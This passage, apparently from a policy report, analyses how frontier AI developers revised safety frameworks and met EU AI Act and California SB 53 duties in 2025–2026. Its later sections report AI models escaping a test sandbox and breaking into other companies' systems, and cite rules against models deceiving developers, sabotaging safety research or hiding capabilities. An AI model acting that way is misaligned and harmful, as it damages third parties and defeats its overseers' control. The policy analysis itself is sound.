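
The remaining explanation is that developers promise less because their promises are becoming enforceable. Suppose a developer plans ten releases next year and wants to give outside testers four weeks with each model, but expects to miss that target once. Breaking a voluntary promise would be embarrassing, but under SB 53 it could also lead to a state lawsuit and a fine. The developer can avoid that risk by promising testers "appropriate" time while still giving them the same access. Stelling and colleagues add that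 it remains legally unclear what counts as a violation, which gives lawyers another reason to prefer cautious wording.

A few revisions suggest that the law influenced developers' commitments. Microsoft had promised to discuss improvements to its framework every six months, but in February 2026 it changed this to at least every twelve. In its changelog, Microsoft wrote that it was adjusting the schedule "to align with regulatory obligations", and the EU's Code of Practice requires a review at least every twelve months. Microsoft may not have been responding to the threat of a fine. Once a law sets a minimum frequency, a company that had promised more frequent reviews can reduce them to that minimum. In June 2026, about a month before the European enforcement date, xAI replaced a numerical limit on how often its models may be dishonest in a test with a general statement about judging whether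 "systemic" risks, a term used in the AI Act, are acceptable.

Other revisions fit this explanation badly. Anthropic weakened or removed many commitments in October 2024, about two weeks after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which made an enforceable California rule less likely. In December 2025 it published a separate document for legal compliance, which should have made its voluntary framework less risky to keep, but two months later it removed the framework's promise to pause unilaterally. Its lawyers may have worried that a court would hold it to both documents, but competition seems a simpler explanation.

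### Evidence that could separate the explanations

All three explanations can produce the same edit, so reading the frameworks more carefully will not show which is correct. Each explanation implies that different things should have happened besides the edit.

| Evidence | Developer intends to do less | Promise was unrealistic | Promise became enforceable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before and after the revision | Fewer or shorter tests | Different tests, or the same ones if it never kept the promise | The same tests |
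| Models released afterward | Some that the old rule would have stopped for good reason | Some that the old rule would have stopped needlessly | The same models as under the old rule |
| Promises that no authority can enforce | Also weaker | Also weaker | Largely unchanged |
| Who asked for the edit | Managers worried about cost or delay | Staff who run the tests | Lawyers |

Outsiders could check developers' commitments against the technical reports published with their models. If a developer drops a promise of outside testing but its next three reports still describe thorough outside tests, it probably changed only its wording. If the tests disappear, the weaker promise was an early sign of a change in practice. Researchers could also compare new commitments with the text of SB 53 and the Code of Practice. If developers add commitments that closely match the legal requirements and cut promises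 that go beyond them, that would suggest they are rewriting their frameworks to fit the law.

Test records, internal drafts and legal advice would be better evidence, but they are mostly private. Stelling and colleagues note that without independent audits, outsiders can't tell a company that does more than it promises from one that does less. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* for rigorous outside assessment of leading developers' safety and security practices. Zhu proposes the easier step of making developers list every material change to their frameworks and its direction. The AI Office already receives each updated framework from signatories of the Code within five business days, so it could compare the versions itself.

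An auditor would need to return more than once, because a change in a commitment's wording can later lead to a change in testing. A lawyer may remove a promise to run a test only because it is about to become enforceable, while the testing team keeps running the test. A year later, a manager whose release is running late may cut the test because the framework no longer requires it.

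## What AI developers did as the European and Californian dates approached

Putting developers' documents and decisions in date order narrows down the possible reasons for a change in behavior, though it can't prove any of them. A safety document published in 2023 can't be a response to a law that California passed in 2025, but one published two days before that law took effect may well be. The record is good on what developers signed and published but poor on what they did internally.

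### Signing the Code of Practice

The Code that the Commission published on 10 July 2025 has three chapters. The Commission explains in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that the chapters on transparency and copyright give every provider of general-purpose models a way to show compliance. The third chapter, on safety and security, is only for models with "systemic risk", for now mostly those trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Prović (2025), in *From Code to Compliance*, reports that the Code's drafters expected this chapter to cover between five and 15 providers at a time, although about 33 models then exceeded the threshold.

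A developer that follows the safety chapter writes a safety framework with risk thresholds set in advance. It assesses each model against those thresholds at planned points during development. It sends the AI Office a report on the model at release or shortly afterward. It also has to decide who in the company is responsible for risk and set up a process for reporting incidents.

Signing the Code is voluntary, but the AI Act's duties apply to a company whether or not it signs. The European Commission told companies that it would mainly check whether signatories were following the Code. A company that did not sign would have to explain its own measures, for instance by comparing them with the Code's, and might face more requests for information and access to its models. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories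 could also expect smaller fines.

The Commission also said that if a company did not carry out every commitment immediately after signing, the AI Office would assume good faith and help it catch up. A signatory could withdraw at any time. Signing in July 2025 therefore placed little immediate burden on a company and brought it some goodwill.

Kroet (2025) counted 26 signatories to the EU's AI Code of Practice on 1 August, the day before the duties began, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, IBM and OpenAI. Anthropic and Mistral signed as well. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it has to show compliance on transparency and copyright another way. Meta refused to sign, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, argued that the Code created legal uncertainties for developers and that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI" (Kroet, 2025, *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*).

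The European Commission listed 28 full signatories in April 2026 but only 21 by September. Eight small companies had left the list and one had joined, but no large developer had done either. Neither list includes a Chinese developer.

The signatories promised to meet duties they would have had anyway, so any evidence that they changed their behavior has to come from what they did after signing.

### Releases around 2 August 2025

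Providers had two more years to comply for any model they had put on the market before 2 August 2025. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) adds that they need not retrain these older models where that is impossible, and may leave gaps in their paperwork if they disclose and justify the gaps. Truck buyers had responded to a similar exemption by buying early. If AI developers had responded by releasing models early, there should have been a rush of releases in late July.

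The largest releases of that summer suggest that developers did not rush to launch before the deadline. OpenAI released its gpt-oss models and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 on 5 August, and OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August. All three launches came too late to qualify for the extra time, GPT-5 by five days. A company that valued the extra time highly could probably have brought a launch forward by a week.

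The exemption was much less useful to a developer than to a truck owner, because a developer replaces its best model within months and has to complete the paperwork for the next one. The Commission also couldn't fine anyone for another year, so there was no immediate penalty for missing the date.

### A year of duties without fines

Since August 2025, the AI Act has required providers to publish a summary of the content they used to train each model, so that copyright holders and others can find out whether developers used their work. This duty is an unusually good test of what companies do before enforcement, because hardly any developer had published anything so detailed before and anyone can check whether a summary exists.

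The Commission published the template on 24 July 2025, nine days before the duty began. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) describes the template as a six-page form. It covers public and private datasets, material collected from websites, data from users, and synthetic (AI-generated) data.

Large developers mostly ignored the form at first. In December, *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025), by the digital policy group Open Future, examined GPT-5, Google's Gemini 3 and Mistral's new models, all released after the duty began. Each model came with only a short passage about its training data, much like those OpenAI and Google had published with earlier models. All three companies had signed the Code. Open Future suspected that they were stalling until enforcement began and that each was waiting for another to publish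 first.

The later counts fit that suspicion:

| Date of count | Summaries found | Models apparently missing one |
|---|---|---|
| 12 January 2026 | 5 | Not counted |
| Mid-2026 | 11 | Not counted |
| 7 August 2026 | 39 | 20 |
| Later in 2026 | 80 | 46 |

Blankvoort and colleagues found the first five summaries after what they call an exhaustive search, and none came from a major provider. In March, *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, published by Tech Policy Press, reported that open-source developers were leading. Maynard, who collected the summaries on a personal website, made the mid-2026 count. It included at least one each from Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, but none from Anthropic, Mistral or xAI. The AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin that includes two of the January researchers, made the last two counts,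 the earlier one five days after the Commission gained the power to fine.

These counts somewhat exaggerate the speed of the change, because different people made them and the documents are hard to find. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) describes finding the pages of Google, Anthropic and Mistral almost by accident, and OpenAI's in a general help article. Some summaries may have been online for weeks before anyone noticed. The number of models was also growing, and the proportion with a summary was no higher in the last count (63%) than in August (66%).

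Still, even a slow company would not need a year to complete a new form. The AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* lists summaries for Claude Opus 4.7 and many later models. It found none for six models that Anthropic released between August 2025 and February 2026, each of which should have had one at launch. Anthropic seems to have started to comply for models released from spring 2026 onward, as enforcement approached, without adding the missing summaries for earlier models.

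Signing the Code made little visible difference. Maynard's count includes Meta, which had refused to sign, but not Anthropic or Mistral, which had both signed.

Many of the summaries are also thin. The AI Accountability Lab gives its best grades to small open developers such as Pleias and the Swiss AI Initiative. Anthropic and Meta mostly get a C for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, and OpenAI does only slightly better. In August, the lab had found no provider that named the websites it collected data from, although the template asks for them. Most providers mentioned Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, without giving the version. The researchers based the grades on their own reading of the Act, and a regulator might accept less.

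Unlike a safety framework, a training-data summary lists websites whose owners could use it as evidence in a copyright lawsuit. This gave developers a reason to delay publishing it. The AI Accountability Lab noted that none of the summaries mentioned the data sources at issue in current lawsuits over AI training. Open Future suggests that developers may also have delayed because honest summaries would show that all the large developers train on nearly the same material.

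Microsoft is an exception to the general lateness. It has published summaries for about a dozen older models, including Phi-1 and Phi-2 from 2023, a year before the August 2027 deadline, which is anticipatory compliance in the strict sense. But these are small models that anyone can download, not Microsoft's most valuable products, and its summary for Phi-4 received a D for transparency and an F for usefulness.

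### The first information requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after gaining the power to enforce, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler's firm, which represents providers in these matters, describes the earlier supervision as "very cooperative".

In its requests, the AI Office assumed that companies had used the year to prepare. It expected a provider to have checked whether its models counted as general-purpose or posed systemic risk, drafted its documentation and appointed a representative in the EU. It also expected the provider to have signed the Code or met the contents of all three of its chapters in another way. Providers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions.

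More than 30 providers received requests, according to *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), a post on the Spanish technology blog TIC's en la Web. Some requests concerned the safety of the most advanced models, and others concerned copyright and transparency. The latter went especially to companies that had stayed out of the voluntary talks with the AI Office or had not published training summaries. A misleading answer can bring a fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

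The AI Office therefore seems to have shared the outside researchers' view that a number of companies were not ready a year after their duties began. The companies' answers are not public, so the requests are much weaker evidence of how well developers had prepared on safety. Checking the answers will also take time, because the unit responsible has 36 people, about one for each provider that received a request (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

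### What California required and what developers had published

SB 53 asks for much more than a safety framework and a report with each new model. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archive of AI laws, requires a large frontier developer to:

- review its framework at least once a year, and cover ten subjects in it, including outside assessments, the security of unreleased model weights and the risks of using its own models internally;
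- send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months;
- report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days, and tell a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury;
- make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or about whether it follows its framework.

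A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The developer must also give staff who work on these risks an anonymous way to raise concerns inside the company, and update them every month on what it has done in response.

According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, the law "simply requires developers to explain whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks. The law sets no standard for how well they must do so.

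The table shows what six large developers had published by each date, based mainly on the framework versions Zhu collected. A dash means Zhu traced no major revision in that period.

| Developer | Documents before Newsom signed SB 53 | New documents before 1 January 2026 | New documents in 2026 | New practice that the law might explain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Framework since 2023 | Separate compliance document, December | Revised framework, February | None on public record |
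| Google DeepMind | Framework since 2024, revised September 2025 | – | Revised framework | Safety reviews of large internal deployments |
| Meta | Framework since February 2025 | – | Much longer framework, April | None on public record |
| Microsoft | Framework since February 2025 | – | Revised framework, February | None on public record |
| OpenAI | Framework since 2023, revised April 2025 | – | Frontier Governance Framework, May | None on public record |
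| xAI | Draft in February 2025, final version in August | Revised framework, 30 December | Revised framework, June | None on public record |

Only Anthropic and xAI clearly published something new in the three months between the statute's signing and the date it began to apply. The other developers may have posted compliance statements elsewhere on their websites, but they already had frameworks, and the statute lets a company use an existing framework if it covers the required subjects.

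Several of the 2026 documents relate more to Europe. *OpenAI's EU AI Act Statement Skips Training Data* (2026) describes the company's Frontier Governance Framework as mapping its existing safety procedures to the Code's disclosure requirements. The framework is useful to a regulator, but it redescribes procedures that OpenAI already had.

The last column is nearly empty partly because outsiders see so little. It is also unclear whether the bill prompted the one entry. Google DeepMind extended its safety reviews to large internal deployments a week before Newsom signed the bill, when the text already required developers to address internal use. But the company said its reason was that models able to speed up AI research could be dangerous before anyone outside had access to them.

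### Laws that copied existing practice

All six developers had at least a draft framework before the July 2025 amendments added the framework requirement to SB 53, so that requirement cannot be why they wrote one.

Europe's Code also followed existing practice. Prović, who works at the AI Office, writes that the Code's safety framework mirrors policies OpenAI and Anthropic had already drawn up, but asks for more specific content. In *EU Rules for General Purpose AI Model Developers Are Ready*, Caroli and Uuk (2025) point out that many developers had published frameworks before the Paris summit, and that the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own association, had acknowledged that the Code largely matched the industry's best practices.

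Caroli and Uuk argued against a delay because companies that already did most of what the rules required did not need more time. But the same fact weakens any claim that the coming rules improved safety. A company that complies on the first day with a rule modeled on its own policy may have spent nothing beyond its lawyers' time. In the formal models, even a very weak threat is enough to make a company comply with a rule that costs it almost nothing.

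Caroli and Uuk made an exception for transparency and copyright, where they judged that developers' published policies fell short and that developers lacked "the willingness to do it". They wrote this just before the Code came out, and events over the following year supported their view. Developers were ready with safety frameworks, where the law had followed their existing practice, but were late with training summaries, which they had not been in the habit of publishing.

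Writing an existing voluntary practice into law can still be worthwhile. When xAI released Grok 4 without a model card in July 2025, it broke no Californian law. A large developer that did the same with a new frontier model today could be fined. The law also covers companies that had not adopted the practice voluntarily, and makes it riskier for a company to quietly abandon its framework.

### Practices that the laws plausibly explain

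Duties that companies had little reason to take on without the laws are a better test of the laws' own effect.

| Duty | Before the laws | What the laws added | Can outsiders see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Published by all six developers above | A duty to follow it | Yes |
| Report with each new model | Common, with exceptions | Compulsory at release | Yes |
| Training-data summary (EU) | A short passage at most | A standard six-page form | Yes, if they can find it |
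| Internal-use risk summaries (California) | No regular reports to the state | A summary every three months | No |
| Incident reports (California) | Voluntary disclosure | A 15-day deadline | Only totals, from 2027 |
| Anonymous channel for staff (California) | At some companies | Monthly updates | Rarely |

The summaries on internal use are the clearest case. Developers use their most capable models internally for months before releasing them, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that covering this stage adds to developers' obligations. Developers have no obvious commercial reason to send risk summaries to a state emergency office four times a year, so if they are sending them, the law is almost certainly why.

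Outsiders cannot confirm that they are. According to the Assembly analysis, legislators removed these assessments from the bill's public disclosure requirements, and the summaries are exempt from California's public records law. The wording also allows a developer to do little. A developer must send a summary of "any assessment" it makes, and its framework must describe how it assesses internal use, but it chooses how often and how thoroughly to do so.

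OpenAI and Anthropic had whistleblowing policies before SB 53 passed. OpenAI published its policy after press reports that its exit agreements stopped former employees from criticizing the company. Anthropic promised in its October 2024 framework that staff could report breaches of it anonymously. SB 53 added the monthly updates and protected staff who go to the state's Attorney General. The law probably mattered most at companies without a whistleblowing policy. The Code did less, because its final text only refers to the existing EU directive on whistleblowers, which Prović thinks would probably not protect employees in the United States.

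In all these cases, the practices that the Californian law is most likely to have created are also the hardest to observe. Counting documents usually overstates the response to a coming rule, but here it could understate the response, because a developer might have begun seriously assessing internal use in December 2025 without any public record of it.

### The first alleged breach

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, on 5 February 2026, five weeks after SB 53 began to apply. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes it as the first model OpenAI treated as "High" risk for cybersecurity under its framework. It was also the first to pass the thresholds on all three of OpenAI's hacking tests, which cover puzzles for security professionals, flaws in real web applications and attacks on a simulated network. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model was dangerous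 enough to count as High but could not rule it out, so it applied the safeguards it uses against human attackers.

A watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of leaving out other safeguards that its own framework required. These were meant to stop the model itself from deceiving its developers, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026). Leaving them out could now violate California law.

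OpenAI replied that it was "confident in our compliance". It said its framework called for these safeguards only when a model combined high cybersecurity risk with the ability to work independently for long periods, which GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown in tests. OpenAI admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the system card. Nathan Calvin of Encode, which co-sponsored SB 53, read the same documents and saw no ambiguity.

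The dispute depends partly on how OpenAI handled uncertainty. OpenAI applied the safeguards against attackers because it couldn't rule out that the model was highly capable at hacking. It didn't apply the other safeguards because its tests had not shown long-range autonomy, though it said it had no definitive way to measure that. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier, less capable model had already led public rankings for completing tasks independently. OpenAI may have read its framework as intended, but that reading was less cautious about autonomy than about hacking.

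California's Attorney General would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The statute excuses a developer's misleading statement if it was reasonable and made in good faith, but the text of that exception does not cover a failure to follow the framework. A court would therefore have to decide what the framework meant.

The episode also shows how little the law requires. OpenAI could have complied with the same model and the same safeguards by rewriting the disputed sentence before the release and publishing a justification within 30 days. Tyler Johnston, the founder of The Midas Project, described the minimum as adopting a safety plan of one's choice and being honest about it. Other developers may conclude that precise promises are a legal risk, which is one possible reason for the weaker wording that Zhu found.

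### An incident that California's law did not clearly cover

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report this, because the duty covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm.

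The statute also covers some incidents in which no one is injured. A developer must report a model that deceives it to get around its controls if this makes a catastrophe materially more likely, unless the deception happens in a test designed to provoke it. KQED reads this exception as covering OpenAI's test, but that test measured hacking ability, not deception. Whether OpenAI had to report therefore depends on whether its models deceived the company and how much they raised the risk of a catastrophe. The public accounts do not settle either point.

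OpenAI told the public anyway, and a spokesperson said the company had been in touch with law enforcement and other authorities. Hugging Face had already announced the break-in, so OpenAI could hardly have stayed silent for long, and its disclosure is poor evidence that the law worked. KQED reports that only OpenAI and Anthropic have publicly disclosed models escaping their test environments. Other developers may have had no such incidents, or no reason to disclose them.

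The Code commits signatories to a process for reporting serious incidents, but the Commission could not yet enforce the duties behind it. Brando Benifei, who had led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU learned of the break-in from a company's blog post, according to the Chinese news outlet Yicai (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*).

### Enforcement dates and the cost of a duty

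Developers seem to have met California's date more punctually than Europe's. California's immediate threat of fines may not fully explain the difference, because the two laws also had different requirements. SB 53 mostly required documents that the large developers already had, while the European training summary was new and could expose them to lawsuits.

A comparison within Europe helps a little to distinguish these explanations. In the autumn of 2025, the same companies faced safety duties and the training-summary duty under the same law, with no fines for either. They already had safety frameworks, but they published almost no training summaries. So the start of a legal duty was not enough to make most of them do something burdensome, even after they had signed a code promising to do it.

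California offers a rough check on the role of enforcement. Its training data law, AB 2013, began to apply on 1 January 2026 with no one-year grace period. OpenAI and Anthropic posted short statements under it at about that time, months before researchers found European summaries from either company. xAI sued to block the law a few days before it applied. The Californian statements can be vaguer than the European form, so they are easier to publish, but they suggest that OpenAI and Anthropic could have described their training data earlier than they did in Europe.

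Besides the prospect of enforcement, developers in 2026 faced private talks with the AI Office, press coverage of the missing summaries, and grades published by researchers. Any of these could have changed a company's behavior without the threat of a fine. The approaching enforcement date probably strengthened all three, because a missing document makes a better news story when a regulator will soon have the power to punish the omission.

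It is hard to tell from either sequence whether developers tested their models more carefully before the dates than they would have otherwise. From January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must give the legislature and the governor anonymized information about the incidents it has reviewed. Those reports will have no baseline, because developers did not have to report such incidents to the state in 2025.

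## What AI developers and their staff say moved them

Documents and dates rarely show why a company acted. Staff know more, because some of them were in the meetings where colleagues debated new safety tests. Their accounts are good evidence of how an expected law enters a company's decisions, but weak evidence that the law changed the outcome. A manager who attributes last year's safety budget to a coming law can't know what the budget would have been without it, and executives choose which reasons to publish.

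### Staff who use a coming law as an argument

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies published between 2019 and August 2025 about people who build AI at companies. "Responsible AI" here covers work on fairness, privacy, transparency and safety. The reviewers conclude that the prospect of regulation can change a company before anyone enforces it. Companies that expect scrutiny often write internal policies, create specialist jobs and fund oversight.

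The studies suggest that staff who want to do responsible-AI work cite legal risk when they ask for time and money, because they usually can't order the work themselves. More than 120 of the 161 studies also mention that companies give this work less priority than other AI development. A manager who is unmoved by an ethical argument may still worry about losing access to a regulated market. Deng and colleagues found that citing legal risk works particularly well in companies with an established legal or compliance department, and that staff cited forthcoming laws such as the EU AI Act as well as existing ones.

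The reviewers cite six studies for this point without separating expected law from existing law. In the most relevant, Schiff, Kelley and Camacho Ibáñez (2024) interviewed 34 people in seven countries who were involved in auditing AI for ethical problems. Such auditing had grown quickly because companies expected rules that would encourage or require it. But the audits concentrated on bias, privacy and explainability, in line with regulators' emphasis on technical risks. They tended to lack measures of success and reports to outsiders, and the auditors struggled to work out what the regulations meant.

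Another of the six, by Orr and Davis (2020), offers less support. Their 21 interviewees, all AI practitioners in Australia, saw themselves as working within limits set by more powerful bodies. According to Deng and colleagues, the law practitioners had in mind at that time was mainly privacy law, which they associated more with software in general than with AI.

Few researchers have followed up with the same people. Vaast (2025) interviewed 26 practitioners in 2020 and again in 2023, when they reported a broad shift toward treating AI ethics as important. In between, European lawmakers proposed and debated the AI Act and OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the interviews can't separate their effects.

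Studies of finance, healthcare and human resources, where privacy and anti-discrimination laws already applied, found that companies often made fairness testing a formal requirement but rarely assigned anyone with the expertise to do it. If binding laws led mostly to paperwork, expected ones may well do the same. Deng and colleagues warn that responsible-AI work may already be turning into "symbolic compliance", as happened when American employers built up personnel departments in response to anti-discrimination law.

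The reliance on interviews also favors the finding. Researchers used interviews in 106 of the studies and controlled experiments in only two. Many interviewees worked on responsible AI themselves, and people who have used an argument to get a budget are likely to believe that it worked. Most of the studies also concern older kinds of AI. Deng and colleagues name OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind as places that researchers still need to study, so most of the testimony about frontier developers comes from public statements by the companies and their employees.

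### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Anthropic first published its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The third version, published on 24 February 2026, removed the promise to pause if safeguards fell behind the company's models. Anthropic (2026) explained the decision in a detailed post.

Anthropic wrote that it had originally hoped the policy would push its own staff to build safeguards and lead rivals to adopt similar policies, which might then inform laws. Some later safeguards would probably be too difficult for one company to put in place alone. Anthropic had hoped that by the time its models needed them, the dangers would be clear and it could work with governments on them, so the promise depended partly on governments acting in time.

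The bet partly worked, as OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months and lawmakers later wrote such frameworks into their rules. But Anthropic often couldn't tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, yet even an extensive laboratory trial left it unclear whether the risk was high. The company also cited a report in which the research organization RAND judged that stopping the most capable state hackers from stealing a model was "currently not possible". It complained, too, that "government action on AI safety has moved slowly" and that politicians had come to put competitiveness and growth first.

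Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. The company also promised to publish a Risk Report every three to six months and a roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as public goals rather than "hard commitments".

In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an assessment for the research organization GovAI, Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to view it more favorably. Anthropic had not lowered any safeguard already in place, and its old promise of strong future safeguards had always contained an escape clause. From the second version on, the clause let the company relax its safeguards if a rival was about to reach the same threshold without equivalent ones. The new policy starts from weaker future safeguards, which Anthropic will strengthen if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead.

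Williams and Freund would rather see Anthropic retreat honestly than make a promise it wouldn't keep. They still think the retreat makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and they worry that other developers will use it as an excuse. They also argue that if, as Anthropic reasons, only regulation can stop careless companies from overtaking careful ones, Anthropic should have campaigned harder for regulation.

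Critics were angrier about the broken promise. Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people had relied on it, and that breaking it made future trust and coordination harder, both with Anthropic and between AI companies and governments. The post quotes Oliver Habryka, who recalls more than a dozen times when Anthropic employees described the policy as binding. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, conceded that many employees, Thomas included, had made the commitments sound much more ironclad than they turned out to be, and called this poor judgment. Mowshowitz also objects to treating politics as something outside Anthropic's influence, since its leaders had seldom told the public how urgently they wanted governments to act.

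### Whether slow lawmaking weakened the promise

Statements by Anthropic's staff give some support to the idea that developers abandon promises when the law they expected doesn't arrive. Sam Bowman, an Anthropic researcher, wrote that the company had misjudged how policy and coordination would develop. According to Thomas, the early commitments were meant to make similar legal requirements more likely by showing that such commitments worked, and this failed partly because political will changed. Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, wrote that the situation might be different if there were broad political will to treat AI like nuclear power.

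Yet by the time version 3.0 appeared, SB 53 had applied for nearly two months and the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models for more than six. Neither law required every developer to stop at the same point, which is what Anthropic wanted. In most of the formal models, a company volunteers because it fears a law, whereas Anthropic says it wanted one because it would also bind its competitors. As such a law became less likely, Anthropic was more likely to have to stop alone if it kept its promise.

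Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". A law covering all developers would have removed that objection, so slow lawmaking and competition are hard to separate as explanations.

The problem with the thresholds depends less on politics. Thomas said that specifying precise thresholds years in advance had proved extremely hard, and it would have been just as hard with a sympathetic Congress. Thomas also recalled that staff could read early discussion of something like version 3.0 by January 2025, so the revision was not a sudden response to events in early 2026. That timing doesn't rule out a political cause, though, because Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 only a few months earlier.

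The promise had also become harder to keep. In 2023 Anthropic was a small company and a pause was a distant possibility, but by 2026 some of its models had come close to the thresholds and it had far more business to lose. It kept the safeguards it had already built and gave up the promise that might have forced it to pause. We would expect that under any of these explanations. The episode is good evidence that a company won't keep a promise alone for long if it could lose a lot of business by doing so, but it doesn't show how much lawmakers' slowness contributed.

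### The employees' letter

Five months later, employees across the industry signed a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help make a slowdown possible. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the signatories included senior executives. They wanted the government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). A few days later, Willison (2026) put the number of signatories at 1,324, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

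OpenAI endorsed the letter as a company. It said in a statement, which Mowshowitz reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future" and that OpenAI hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. Neither the letter nor the statement committed anyone to slow down now, so a company could support both without changing its plans, much as electric utilities could join Climate Challenge and do nothing.

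An expected law also doesn't explain the letter's timing very well. The letter appeared on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models had also hacked a second company, Modal Labs. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and that it had forced OpenAI to pause its model training. Organizers probably began work on the letter before the disclosure, but the incident must have made the letter easier to sign.

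OpenAI's pause is one of the clearer changes in practice a developer has publicly described, and Altman attributed it to an accident. Developers may respond more to a danger they have just experienced than to a fine they might face next year. But an incident also makes new laws more likely, so a developer that tightens its practices afterward may be responding to both the danger and the prospect of new laws.

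### A request for law and a delayed training run

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had long complained that governments were too slow for AI, and in *Policy on the AI Exponential* he compared political institutions to Treebeard, the slow-talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings*. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he argued that developers must slow the rate at which they improve their models. His first reason was the speed of progress since the summer.

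In his second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) turned this into an outline for a law. He proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators stationed inside the companies. The government could block risky training runs, and developers would have to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, describes a "speed limit" of this kind as a way to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems take over the work of building their successors.

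In the same essay, Amodei announced what Anthropic would do without a law, including a training delay (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The company had postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment (making models behave as intended). Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

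| What Amodei wants a law to require | What Anthropic does or has announced voluntarily |
|---|---|
| Risk assessments | Risk Reports every three to six months, since February 2026 |
| Outside testing | Pilot reviews of its Risk Reports, required only in narrow circumstances under the February policy |
| Government power to block risky training | A delay of at least six weeks to one training run |
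| A wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next | A 14-day wait before using each new frontier model for capabilities research, as an experiment |

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had already objected to the campaign. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that Sacks was content for the companies to slow down on their own but wanted them disciplined by product liability, meaning lawsuits over harm, rather than by a system of government approval. In CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, he said that fear of AI was "becoming a panic". A month later he attacked a draft bill that, by his account, Anthropic had written and was circulating in Congress. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that the bill would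 cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations and that Sacks expected it to catch many startups eventually. After the November essay, he called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios in *AI leaders beg* (2026).

Some people who want regulation are suspicious too. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow and was preparing to go public. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, Noah (2026) thinks Trump is foolish to reject regulation but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it.

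The charge of regulatory capture fits some parts of the plan better than others. Audits and resident evaluators would cost a small developer nearly as much as a large one, so they would burden small developers more, especially under a low threshold. The waiting period would apply first to the developer with the strongest model, and rivals could use the time to catch up. A company that wanted only to protect its lead would have little reason to propose that. Amodei's sincerity doesn't settle whether the charge is right, because a sincere executive can still overlook how a rule would hurt smaller competitors.

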